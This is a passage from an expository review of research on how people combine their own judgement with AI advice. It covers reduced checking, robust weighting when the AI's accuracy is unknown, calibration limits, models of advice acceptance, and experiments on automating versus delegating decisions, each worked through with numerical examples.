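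They also prove that advice never lowers decision quality when the state has only two possible values. The checking example has two possible answers, yet accuracy still falls. The theorem doesn't apply because the check takes a fixed amount of effort. In their model, the effort of gathering information equals the expected reduction in the person's uncertainty, and she can gather as much or as little as she likes. If the effort of the full check were proportional to the uncertainty it removed, as measured by Shannon entropy, it would fall from 0.20 to 0.12 once the AI had made her 85% sure. That is less than the 0.15 she gains by checking, so she would still check.

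The theorem is therefore only partly reassuring. Its assumption about the effort or money needed to get information seems reasonable for reading or thinking, which may take less effort when someone already has a good idea of the answer. But it doesn't fit a blood test, which costs the same whatever the doctor believes.

With three states, advice can do harm even under their assumption. Their example concerns a treatment that gains 1 for patients with a mild illness, gains 3 for severe cases, and loses 3 for patients who shouldn't have it. These groups make up 30%, 10% and 60% of patients. Leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The AI identifies every severe case correctly but can't tell the other two groups apart. The shares treated in the first three rows follow from their payoffs and an entropy-based cost of information:

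| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases treated | 86% | 100% |
| Mild cases treated | 44% | 0% |
| Unsuitable patients treated | 1% | 0% |
| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of information | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net payoff | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates because she might find a severe or a mild case, and both call for treatment. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, finding mild ones alone doesn't justify the effort, so she stops investigating and treats none of the mild cases. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, although her net payoff more than doubles.

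Harm is harder to produce when the task is to classify cases. With entropy-based costs, Chen and colleagues show that advice can't lower decision quality if every correct label is equally valuable, or if there are only three categories. Their smallest harmful example has four categories, three important and one routine. Advice that a case is probably routine shifts some of the person's attention to that possibility and away from telling the important categories apart. The example shows that such harm is possible, but the loss is only about 0.6%.

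Whenever some advice is harmful, there is a way to make the advice steadily more informative, in Blackwell's sense, so that decision quality falls before it rises. Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect, because people are then more likely to use it instead of making their own enquiries.

But extra information can also lead the person to start checking again. Suppose the 85% accurate AI is certain and correct on half the questions and right 70% of the time on the others, and it now shows which questions are in each group. The person checks only the doubtful half. She is right every time, as she was without the AI, and her net payoff rises to 0.9 because she makes half as many checks.

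These results are theoretical, and the radiology experiment doesn't provide evidence for them. Access to the AI made radiologists about 4% slower, so they don't seem to have cut their effort. But Chen and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI predictions reduced people's effort.

### Decision quality or the user's net payoff

Whether the AI in the checking example did harm depends on whose gains and losses count. Chen and colleagues measure decision quality because organisations often judge decisions separately from the effort behind them, which the user makes and others can hardly observe. But if the person in the example bears all the consequences of her answer, her net payoff is the better measure. By that measure she gained 0.05 per question, so it would be odd to call her choice over-reliance.

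If checking takes a fixed amount of effort, the AI can't leave a user worse off by this measure, because she can ignore it and check as before. She can lose this protection if the effort depends on what she believes. Chen and colleagues describe a case, with a cost function other than entropy, in which advice lowers both decision quality and the net payoff. The advice changes her beliefs, which changes the effort needed to get further information, so she can't go back to investigating with the same effort as before.

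Many decisions mainly affect someone other than the person making them. If a correct diagnosis is worth 10 to the patient, a doctor who skips the check saves time worth 0.2 to her, and the patient loses 1.5 on average. Her net payoff doesn't include the patient's loss, and decision quality doesn't include her time. If we count both, the check is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than 1.33 to everyone concerned, since the check raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.15, and 0.15 × 1.33 is 0.2. A hospital could get her to check again by raising her own reward for a correct answer above 1.33, or by making the check quick enough that the time it takes is worth less than 0.15 to her.

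The time she saves may also improve other decisions. Suppose she has 200 cases and time to check only 100. Without the AI, she gets the 100 checked cases right and guesses the rest, for about 150 correct answers. With the AI, she can check 100 and follow its advice on the others, for about 185. The AI lowered her accuracy when she had time to check everything, but it raises her accuracy here, provided she uses her time for checking. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled during the study, with no change in patients' death rate. Comparing accuracy on a fixed set of cases would not show this kind of benefit.

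## Deciding when the adviser's accuracy is unknown

The doctor who skips the check knows that her AI is right 85% of the time. The rational benchmark needs this kind of knowledge because it takes the joint distribution of advice and outcomes as given. A scientist who asks a newly released language model which of her untested experiments will work does not know how often the model is right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can use the advice and be sure of doing no worse than if she had ignored it.

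### What she can know before any results come in

In their main model, the state $\theta$ is a number, such as the size of an experimental effect. The person's signal $H$ and the AI's signal $A$ are both noisy measurements of it:

$$H=\lambda_H\theta+\varepsilon_H,\qquad A=\lambda_A\theta+\varepsilon_A$$

The state $\theta$ and the errors $\varepsilon$ follow normal distributions with mean zero, and the two errors may be correlated. The person estimates $\theta$, and her loss is the squared distance between her estimate and $\theta$. Byun and Wilder scale $H$ so that her best estimate without the AI is $H$.

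The scientist knows everything about the joint distribution except the covariance between $A$ and $\theta$, which measures how closely the AI's answers follow the truth. This assumption is reasonable because she can easily ask the model about hundreds of possible experiments and compare its answers with her own, but she has to run the experiments to compare its answers with the truth.

Each value of the covariance that she can't rule out gives one possible distribution, and these distributions form her *uncertainty set*. A rule that uses the AI *dominates* ignoring it if the rule's expected loss is no higher under any distribution in the set and is lower under at least one.

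To build such a rule, Byun and Wilder remove from the advice whatever the person could have predicted from her own signal. What remains is the *AI residual*:

$$r=A-\frac{\text{Cov}(H,A)}{\text{Var}(H)}\,H$$

The residual is positive if the AI's estimate is higher than a person would expect given her own. An ideal agent who knows the whole distribution gains from the AI whenever the residual is correlated with $\theta$, since she can give it a positive or negative weight. Someone who doesn't know whether the correlation is positive or negative may adjust her estimate the wrong way.

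A person can tell which way to adjust her estimate if the AI's covariance with the truth is at least some positive amount $\delta$ and her errors are not positively correlated with the AI's. A surprisingly high answer from the AI then can't result from a shared overestimate, so the truth is probably higher than she thought. She can safely raise her estimate by a small multiple of the residual.

### When the errors are positively correlated

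Positively correlated errors leave less room. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error covariance in the uncertainty set, meaning the largest covariance between $H$ and $A$ once $\theta$ is fixed. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive weight on the AI is safe if and only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

The fraction is the share of the person's signal that is noise. The gain that she can guarantee by adding a multiple of $A$ to $H$ is

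$$\frac{\Big(\delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(H\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(H)}-\gamma\Big)^2}{\text{Var}(A)}$$

Suppose that her signal has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is noise, and that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5. The error covariance must then be below 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the AI's signal also has a variance of 1, her expected loss without it is 0.667, and the guaranteed gains are:

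| Largest error covariance | Guaranteed gain | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.16 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 or more | None | None |

The condition is simpler than it looks. Only one covariance is unknown, so the AI follows the truth least closely under the same distribution that gives the largest error covariance. Some algebra then reduces the condition to

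$$\text{Cov}(H,A)<\delta$$

She can calculate the left-hand side by comparing the AI's answers with hers, without seeing any outcomes. In the example it equals $\gamma+0.3$, so it must be below 0.5. She can therefore rely on the AI if she is sure that its answers covary more with the truth than with her own.

If she is sure of the opposite, she can also guarantee a gain by giving the AI a negative weight. (Byun and Wilder's "only if" applies to positive weights.) No weight is safe when she can't tell which covariance is larger.

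To see what the guarantee costs, let the AI's covariance with her answers be 0.4. If she believes that its covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, the cautious rule is to add 0.1 × $A$ to her own estimate. The table compares this rule with an ideal agent who knows the true covariance. Negative numbers are improvements:

| True covariance of the AI with the truth | Cautious rule | Ideal agent |
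|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.050 | −0.048 |
| 0.4 | +0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.012 |
| 0.8 | −0.070 | −0.190 |

The first two rows are possible only if her belief is wrong. In the last row her belief is right, but she gets little more than a third of the available gain.

The same condition applies when the person chooses whether to invest in a project that succeeds if $\theta$ exceeds some threshold. The rule is more complicated because advice that raises her estimate of $\theta$ can lower the chance of success if it also reduces her uncertainty. If the threshold is 1 and her estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 16%. Advice that raises the estimate to 0.1 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers the chance to 13%. Byun and Wilder's rule therefore overrides her own choice only if doing so is right under every distribution in the set. It adds a project only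 when a pessimistic estimate of $\theta$ is above the threshold, which means the chance of success must be at least 50%, even if the project is cheap enough to be worthwhile at 30%.

For estimates under squared error, the main result also holds beyond normal distributions, provided that the AI's signal rises with the truth at some minimum rate and its expected error never rises as the person's error rises.

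### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder looked for the helpful kind of error in two datasets. One has 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, which they also put to GPT-5. The other has forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, which they put to GPT-5-mini. They then tried prompts designed to make the models' errors less like people's. These are the correlations between human and model errors:

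| Prompt | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate people's error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from the model's own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | Not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | Not tested |
| Go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |

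The paper's introduction says that prompting a model, for example to focus on factors that others may have missed, meaningfully reduced the correlation. The closest prompts in the table, which asked for different reasoning, hardly changed it. Only the contrarian prompt, which told the model to give an "unreasonable" prediction, had a large effect. On the survey experiments, this prompt raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the error of the human and model combined fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. This fits the theory, although 43 experiments are too few to conclude much from such small differences.

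The ForecastBench figures look unreliable. The human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported an error of 0.101 for the best model on an earlier version of the benchmark in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) did better still. Even more strangely, GPT-5's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when the prompt told it to be unreasonable. The high human error and GPT-5's improvement would both make sense if many of the outcomes or forecasts were coded the wrong way round.

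Even in sound data, a correlation of 0.96 would be weak evidence of shared mistakes if "error" means the forecast minus the outcome. If two people predict the same coin tosses, and each independently says 50%, give or take a random 10 points, their errors correlate at 0.96 because nearly all of each error comes from the coin. Byun and Wilder's theorem concerns the correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed, which is zero in this example.

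In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The same caution applies here. Some of that correlation comes from the shared outcomes, so asking a second model may add more than the figure suggests. Spiro also found that human forecasters before ChatGPT tended to be wrong in the same subject areas as the models, but the comparison covers only five.

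A more direct test is whether adding a model's forecast to an existing one reduces the error. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) ran this test in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* on 4,974 resolved questions, using four fairly weak open models that couldn't search the web. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. The best language model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models' forecasts to them reduced the error by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was similar, but the interval included zero.

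The gain depended on the existing forecast. It was close to zero for Polymarket, a large prediction market. The weight on the models fell from 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 for those with the most. In a separate comparison, a model could add only about half as much value if it was shown the existing forecast before it answered. People who want an independent opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before they share their own.

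Newer systems are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are now probably as accurate as the median superforecaster forecast. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Neither result shows how much a person and one of these systems would gain by combining their forecasts.

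### Why two honest probabilities aren't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that trustworthy probabilities from the AI aren't enough to avoid the scientist's problem on a yes/no question. They assume that the person and the AI both give calibrated probabilities. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer, and they measure success by the share of correct answers.

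They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two, whatever the joint distribution. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same one of the two, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

Averaging the probabilities, for example, is not reliable. Their proof shows how to construct cases where it fails, such as these 18 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Truth |
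|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | Healthy |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | Healthy |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | Ill |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | Ill |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Ill |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | Ill |

Both are calibrated. For instance, the doctor says 75% about eight patients, and six of them are ill. Either alone gets 15 patients right. The average of 75% and 33% is 54%, so the averaging rule calls all four healthy patients ill and gets only 14 right. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result. An ideal agent who knew the table would get all 18 right, because she would know that a 75% and a 33% together mean the patient is healthy.

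Calibration shows how far each party's probability can be trusted on its own, but not how far it can be trusted once the other's is also known. The exception is a calibrated probability of 100%, which the other party's probability cannot change. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes.

The theorem is about accuracy and doesn't hold for squared error, where the average of two probabilities never does worse than the worse forecaster. The average can do worse than the person alone, though, and that is the comparison that matters to Byun and Wilder.

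According to Peng and colleagues, the theorem does not apply when the two predictions are independent or when there are data on how they jointly relate to the outcome. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) used both independence and such data in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They estimated how often people give each answer for each true label, then used Bayes' rule to combine a person's answer with the model's probabilities. On image classification, the combination outperformed both the person and the model, and ten labelled images were enough to estimate the method's parameters.

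The method needs so few examples because it assumes most of what it would otherwise have to estimate. As Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, it treats the person and the model as independent once the true label is fixed. They show that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and that the combined probabilities then become less and less calibrated. A user who relies on the method without checking the assumption risks correlation neglect.

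Someone may also know exactly how accurate each source is but not how their errors are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a treatment that benefits a patient with Covid by 30 and harms one with flu by 20, where the two diseases are equally common. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 10% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average benefit of 8.5 across all patients. Treating everyone with either symptom gives between 7.5 and 10, depending on how often the symptoms occur together in each disease.

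With two states and two actions, the best guarantee provably comes from using the single best source and ignoring the rest. With more actions, different sources can guide different parts of the decision. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for flu and for another illness can base one decision on the cough and the other on the fever.

### Whether a worst-case standard is too cautious

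In all these results, the person guards against the worst distribution she considers possible, however unlikely she thinks it is. The case of the 18 patients shows that averaging can fail, not that it fails often.

The answer changes if she assigns probabilities to the possible distributions. Byun and Wilder note that such a prior averages out to a single joint distribution, under which any non-redundant signal helps. Suppose again that the AI's covariance with her answers is 0.4, and that she thinks its covariance with the truth is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. No positive or negative weight is safe in all three cases. But under squared error only the average covariance with the truth matters. That average is 0.5, so she should give the AI a small positive weight and expect a gain of about 0.012.

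Their theorem therefore applies only to someone who won't commit to a prior, like the person who would say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 40%. Refusing to commit is reasonable when she has no basis for choosing one prior over another, or when she has to justify her decision to people who would choose a different prior.

Even then, requiring that she never do worse than by ignoring the AI protects her from harm caused by the advice but not from missing its benefits. If the true covariance is 0.8, ignoring the AI adds 0.190 to her loss. She could instead minimise her largest possible *regret*, the amount by which her loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true covariance. For covariances between 0.2 and 0.8, this means giving the advice the same small weight as the prior does, which cuts the largest regret from 0.190 to 0.107. Ignoring the AI makes more sense if she is held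 responsible for harm she causes but not for benefits she fails to provide, as a doctor might be.

Collecting outcomes is worth more than choosing between these standards. If she knew which of the three covariances was the true one, her average gain would be 0.083, seven times what she can expect from the prior alone. She needs to find out whether the AI's answers vary with her own errors, and this takes more outcomes when the AI is less useful. If the covariance between the AI's answers and the truth is 0.8, the expected estimate is two standard errors from zero after about 20 outcomes. If it is 0.5, this takes about 270, so a slightly helpful AI may not be worth testing.

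Tiwari and colleagues use outcomes in this gradual way. Their system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. It then estimates one set of weights from all the questions and a separate set for each source, such as a particular market. It relies more on a source's own weights as that source's record grows, and the two sets count equally when the source has 50 resolved questions.

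An adviser's accuracy on old questions may not carry over to new ones. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted combination of human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then tested it on the topic they had left out. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0005 for a combination fitted on that topic. For experiments on framing, leaving the topic out made almost no difference. These figures are rough because each topic includes only a few of the 43 experiments, but a scientist who moves to a new subject can't assume that the weights she gave to human and model forecasts still apply.

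A decision-maker may also never observe the outcomes she needs to judge the adviser's accuracy. In *Is your machine better than you?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) model a person who supervises a machine over many decisions and updates her beliefs about whether it is better than she is. She sometimes overrules the machine, which affects what she learns. For example, a doctor who overrules an AI's recommendation to do a biopsy may never find out whether the patient was ill. They show that under some conditions the supervisor never stops doubting, and regularly overrules the machine without ever dismissing it. She may also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better than she is.

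## Predicting what people do without assuming they maximise utility

The ideal agent's score shows how much advice could be worth. A hospital deciding whether to show doctors an AI's predictions also needs to know what the doctors will do with them, and the rational benchmark predicts that poorly. In the radiology experiment, for example, the AI didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although it would have helped an ideal reader. To forecast behaviour, researchers fit models to choices people have made. They can then look for the advice that works best for people who choose that way, which may differ from the best advice for an ideal agent.

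### Models fitted to people's choices

In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) tried to predict when people accept an AI's recommendation. They asked 404 online workers to judge 40 loan applications each. An AI predicted whether each borrower would default and gave its calibrated confidence. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one cost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other. Participants got no feedback on their decisions.

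The ideal agent's behaviour is easy to work out. Let $b$ be the probability that the AI is right, and let a wrong decision cost $\beta$ times what a correct one earns. Accepting the recommendation is worth $b-\beta(1-b)$ and rejecting it is worth $(1-b)-\beta b$, so the advantage of accepting is

$$(1+\beta)(2b-1)$$

This is positive whenever $b$ is above one half. The AI always recommends the outcome it considers more likely, so someone with no opinion should accept every recommendation. Someone with an opinion should first combine it with the AI's. The size of the penalty doesn't affect either person's decision, because a larger $\beta$ increases the advantage without changing its sign.

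Wang and colleagues describe real people's decisions with a *utility component*, which determines how attractive accepting the AI's advice looks, and a *selection component*, which turns that attractiveness into a choice. They tried several versions of each. In the utility component, people might take the AI's confidence at face value or distort it. They might also combine it with their own opinion, by averaging the two or treating them as independent evidence. In the selection component, people might choose the worse option at a fixed rate, choose it more often when the options are close, or repeat their last choice out of habit.

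Suppose the AI is 70% sure that a borrower will repay, and a participant thinks there is a 60% chance of default. If the two opinions are independent, and repayment and default were equally likely beforehand, the chance of repayment is 61%. The ideal agent accepts the recommendation. In a model where people make more errors when the options are close, the probability of accepting is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(1+\beta)(2b-1)}}$$

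where $\delta$ measures how sensitive the person is to payoffs. If $\delta$ is 2, she accepts 66% of the time under the low penalty and 79% of the time under the high one.

Models that left out people's own opinions predicted badly. The best of them predicted that people would accept the AI's advice at the same rate whatever its confidence, and an ordinary logistic regression did better. Adding people's opinions to both components improved the predictions. The estimated chance of automatically repeating the last choice was zero, so the data didn't support a role for habit. In the best model, people's opinions affected how likely they thought the AI was to be right, and people who agreed with the AI were also more likely to accept its advice than that belief alone would explain.

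Even this model only equalled the logistic regression's average performance, although its performance varied less between test samples. Its advantage is that its parameters are supposed to mean something, but some of them are hard to interpret. The model first shrinks both opinions towards 50% by an amount $\gamma$, then distorts the combined probability by an amount $k$. Wang and colleagues estimated $k$ at 1.99 under the low penalty and 0.63 under the high one, and concluded that people distort probabilities in opposite ways in the two conditions. But if $c$ is the AI's confidence and $h$ is the person's own probability that the AI is right, the two steps together give

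$$\frac{b}{1-b}=\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^{k\gamma}$$

Only the product of $k$ and $\gamma$ affects the model's predictions, so the data can't determine $k$ separately, and we can't infer anything about distortion from $k$ unless we also know $\gamma$.

Wang and colleagues also compared people's final beliefs, which depend on both parameters. They found that higher stakes lowered people's belief that the AI was right and made them rely more on their own judgement. This comparison is sounder, but the formula suggests a different reading, because a smaller $k\gamma$ pulls beliefs towards 50%, which lowers trust in the AI only when the combined evidence favours it.

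Another reason for caution about the effect of stakes is that Wang and colleagues never asked these participants for their own opinions, but estimated them from a pilot study in which 211 other people judged loans alone. If participants read the applications more carefully when the stakes were higher, which would be sensible, their opinions would have been better than the estimates, and this would have appeared in the model as greater reliance on their own judgement.

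### Giving advice the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested a simpler model for numerical forecasts, which they call *naïve advice weighting*. In this model, people take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and use much the same weight in every case, even when they have information the algorithm lacks.

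Suppose a shop manager forecasts demand for 20 products. For 16 of them she has no special knowledge, and the algorithm is exactly right while her own forecast is 20 units off. For the other four she knows about a promotion that the algorithm's data leave out, so she is exactly right and the algorithm is 40 units off. An ideal forecaster would follow the algorithm on the 16 and herself on the four, and make no errors. The results of other policies are:

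| Policy | Error on 16 ordinary products | Error on 4 promoted products | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use her own forecast | 20 | 0 | 320 |
| Always use the algorithm's | 0 | 40 | 320 |
| Always take the midpoint | 10 | 20 | 160 |

The midpoint is the best constant weighting here and halves the squared error, which may be why the habit persists. But it makes her follow the algorithm too little on the ordinary products and too much on the promoted ones, which is a problem of discrimination in Guo and colleagues' terms.

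In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to forecast demand for 20 products. They confirmed the bias towards constant weighting and found that it increased forecasting errors by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, they told people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. Knowing the features was useful because it helps people work out which parts of their knowledge are private. By contrast, earlier experiments found that explanations of how a model reached its prediction often aren't useful.

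A further experiment discouraged averaging and encouraged people to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for their private information. Errors fell by 34%. Using this approach, the shop manager would add 40 units to the forecasts for the four promoted products and leave the rest alone. She would also avoid counting shared evidence twice, because her adjustment uses only information the algorithm lacks.

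People don't always use advice this badly. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and ovens. They had help on three quarters of the photographs from an AI, which shaded each category according to how likely it was. Some people got an AI that was less accurate than they were, others got one about as accurate, and the rest got one that was more accurate.

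People did better with each of the three AIs than without help. Their accuracy came close to a demanding benchmark, which counts a photograph as correct whenever either an unassisted person or the AI would get it right. The evidence is strongest for the least accurate AI, which people clearly outperformed. With the other two, their accuracy was closer to the AI's own, so always following the advice would have worked almost as well.

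Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why people did well: they are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, they had to state their confidence, and they saw the correct answer after every photograph. The experiment didn't vary these conditions separately, so it can't show which mattered.

The tasks differ in two other ways that probably matter. People can check a suggestion of "oven" by looking for an oven in the picture, but a forecaster has nothing on screen to confirm a prediction of 140 units. People may also find it harder to judge how reliable a numerical forecast is. A manager's guess of 120 units looks the same whether or not it draws on inside knowledge, while people can easily see that any answer about a blurred photograph is a guess.

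### When accuracy at each stated probability is enough

A designer may not need a model of how people think. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that on yes/no questions a single curve can be enough. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability $x$ that a statement is true, and let $V(x)$ be the share of statements people judge correctly when they see that probability. If $V(x)$ is low, the designer doesn't need to know whether people distrust the AI, reason badly or stop trying.

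If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore *automate* a case (let the AI decide it) when this probability is above $V(x)$, and *delegate* it to a person otherwise. Automation can raise accuracy only when the user falls short of ideal, because an ideal user could always adopt the AI's answer herself.

For delegated cases, the designer also chooses how much to disclose. If people see only a rough category, such as "probably true", they must act on the average probability within it. Disclosing the exact probability is best if $V$ is convex. The same condition makes advice harmless in Chen and colleagues' theory of reduced inquiry.

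All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies. That assumption can fail when a person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI puts a statement at exactly 50%, she can only guess. If the AI is certain about a statement but the designer hides its answer, and "true" and "false" are equally likely, the message also implies a probability of 50%. But the evidence that made the AI certain makes her certain too, so she is always right. A single curve relating accuracy to implied probability therefore can't describe both cases.

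The problem doesn't arise for an ideal user whose evidence is independent of the AI's, conditional on the truth. It also doesn't arise for someone who gives the AI's number too much or too little weight, as long as she responds to nothing else about the message.

### The fact-checking experiment

To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, taken from a database built on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a further $20 for accurate probabilities.

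People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. These averages conceal large differences between cases:

| AI's probability of "true" | AI alone is right | People who see it are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, but less accurate when it gave a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%. Their accuracy was a roughly convex function of the AI's probability. For example, if the AI gave half of the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%, people who saw these figures would get about 76% right. If they saw only the average, 52.5%, they would get about 63% right.

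The researchers used this curve to predict how well people would do under five policies, and then tested the policies on about 2,000 new participants. In the table, "confident" cases are the ones that the best version of each policy automates:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
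| People see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions are good, especially for policies that the first group of participants had never experienced. The largest error is in the first row, and the curve's main assumption probably explains it. The prediction comes from statements to which the AI assigned a probability of about 65%. Statements that are hard for an AI tend to be slightly harder for people too, so people did better on the full mixture of statements than on these.

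Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when they made every decision. But when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which isn't statistically significant. It also raised the average time per statement from 16 to 20 seconds, counting automated cases as taking no time. When people decided everything with the AI's help, the average was 45 seconds.

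To see whether a better way of combining the AI's probabilities with people's would improve accuracy, the researchers trained a classifier on the AI's probabilities and the probabilities people reported after seeing them. It was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than automation with disclosure. This suggests that people's answers contained little more useful information, at least after they had seen the AI's. People might have contributed more if they had worked harder or judged the statements before seeing the AI's probability.

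The radiology experiment also favoured dividing cases between the AI and people who don't see its predictions. Two experiments aren't enough for a general rule, and both used AI systems that are now old. Agarwal and colleagues say a designer can assess a new AI by putting its distribution of probabilities into the same calculation. That works only if $V$ stays the same. The 62% accuracy at a probability of 50% describes statements that GPT-4o couldn't settle. A better AI would settle many of these, and those it left at 50% might be ones that people can't settle either. The designer would then have to estimate $V$ again.

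### Overconfidence and effort

The curve shows that people would have done better by following the AI's confident predictions, but not why they didn't. They might have underestimated the AI or overestimated their own evidence. Some of their answers suggest the second, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

To separate the explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own evidence with the AI's probability. In a simple version of the model, people gave the AI 0.8 times the weight an ideal agent would, and their own evidence 2.3 times. (The paper's footnote attaches these two numbers the other way round, but that would contradict its main finding.)

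For example, suppose the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, and a participant finds independent evidence that favours "false" by two to one. The correct probability is then 68%. With the estimated weights, leaving out the model's constant term, she would put it at about 39% and wrongly call the statement false.

Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance. If the finding is right, a designer should help people see how often they are wrong, since more proof of the AI's accuracy would help them little.

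The radiologists, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method of analysis.

The fact-checkers also help to explain the good results with photographs. Like the people who sorted photographs, they learned the correct answer after every case and had to say how sure they were, so these two conditions aren't enough for good use of advice. The remaining explanation is that people know how good they are at recognising a clock, but not how good they are at checking a claim after less than a minute's search. (The fact-checkers also judged far fewer cases, so they had less time to learn.)

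Seeing the AI's probability also reduced people's effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Across all statements, people who saw the probability spent 8% less time than people who didn't, and clicked on the search link 11% less often. The researchers estimate that this hardly changed the quality of people's own evidence overall, although the accuracy of that evidence fell by about 2.7 points where the AI was confident that a statement was false. As the theory of reduced inquiry predicts, advice discouraged checking, but the effect was too small to make disclosure harmful.

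### Recommendations that change decisions

A designer who knows how people respond can sometimes help them by giving advice that would be worse if they followed it to the letter. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat a recommendation as something that has an effect only when it changes a decision. In their model, an algorithm recommends "yes", recommends "no" or stays silent. Let $A$ be what the person would decide if the algorithm stayed silent, and $R$ the recommendation. $C$ is 1 if the algorithm makes a recommendation that she would follow, and 0 otherwise. If $Y(\cdot)$ is the payoff of a decision, the average payoff is

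$$\mathbb{E}[Y(A)]+\mathbb{E}\big[C\,(Y(R)-Y(A))\big]$$

The formula assumes that a recommendation never pushes people in the opposite direction. The second term shows that a recommendation has no value where the person ignores it or would have made the same decision anyway. Training an algorithm to be right as often as possible doesn't account for this, so the algorithm may end up less accurate on cases where people need help and more accurate on cases where they don't.

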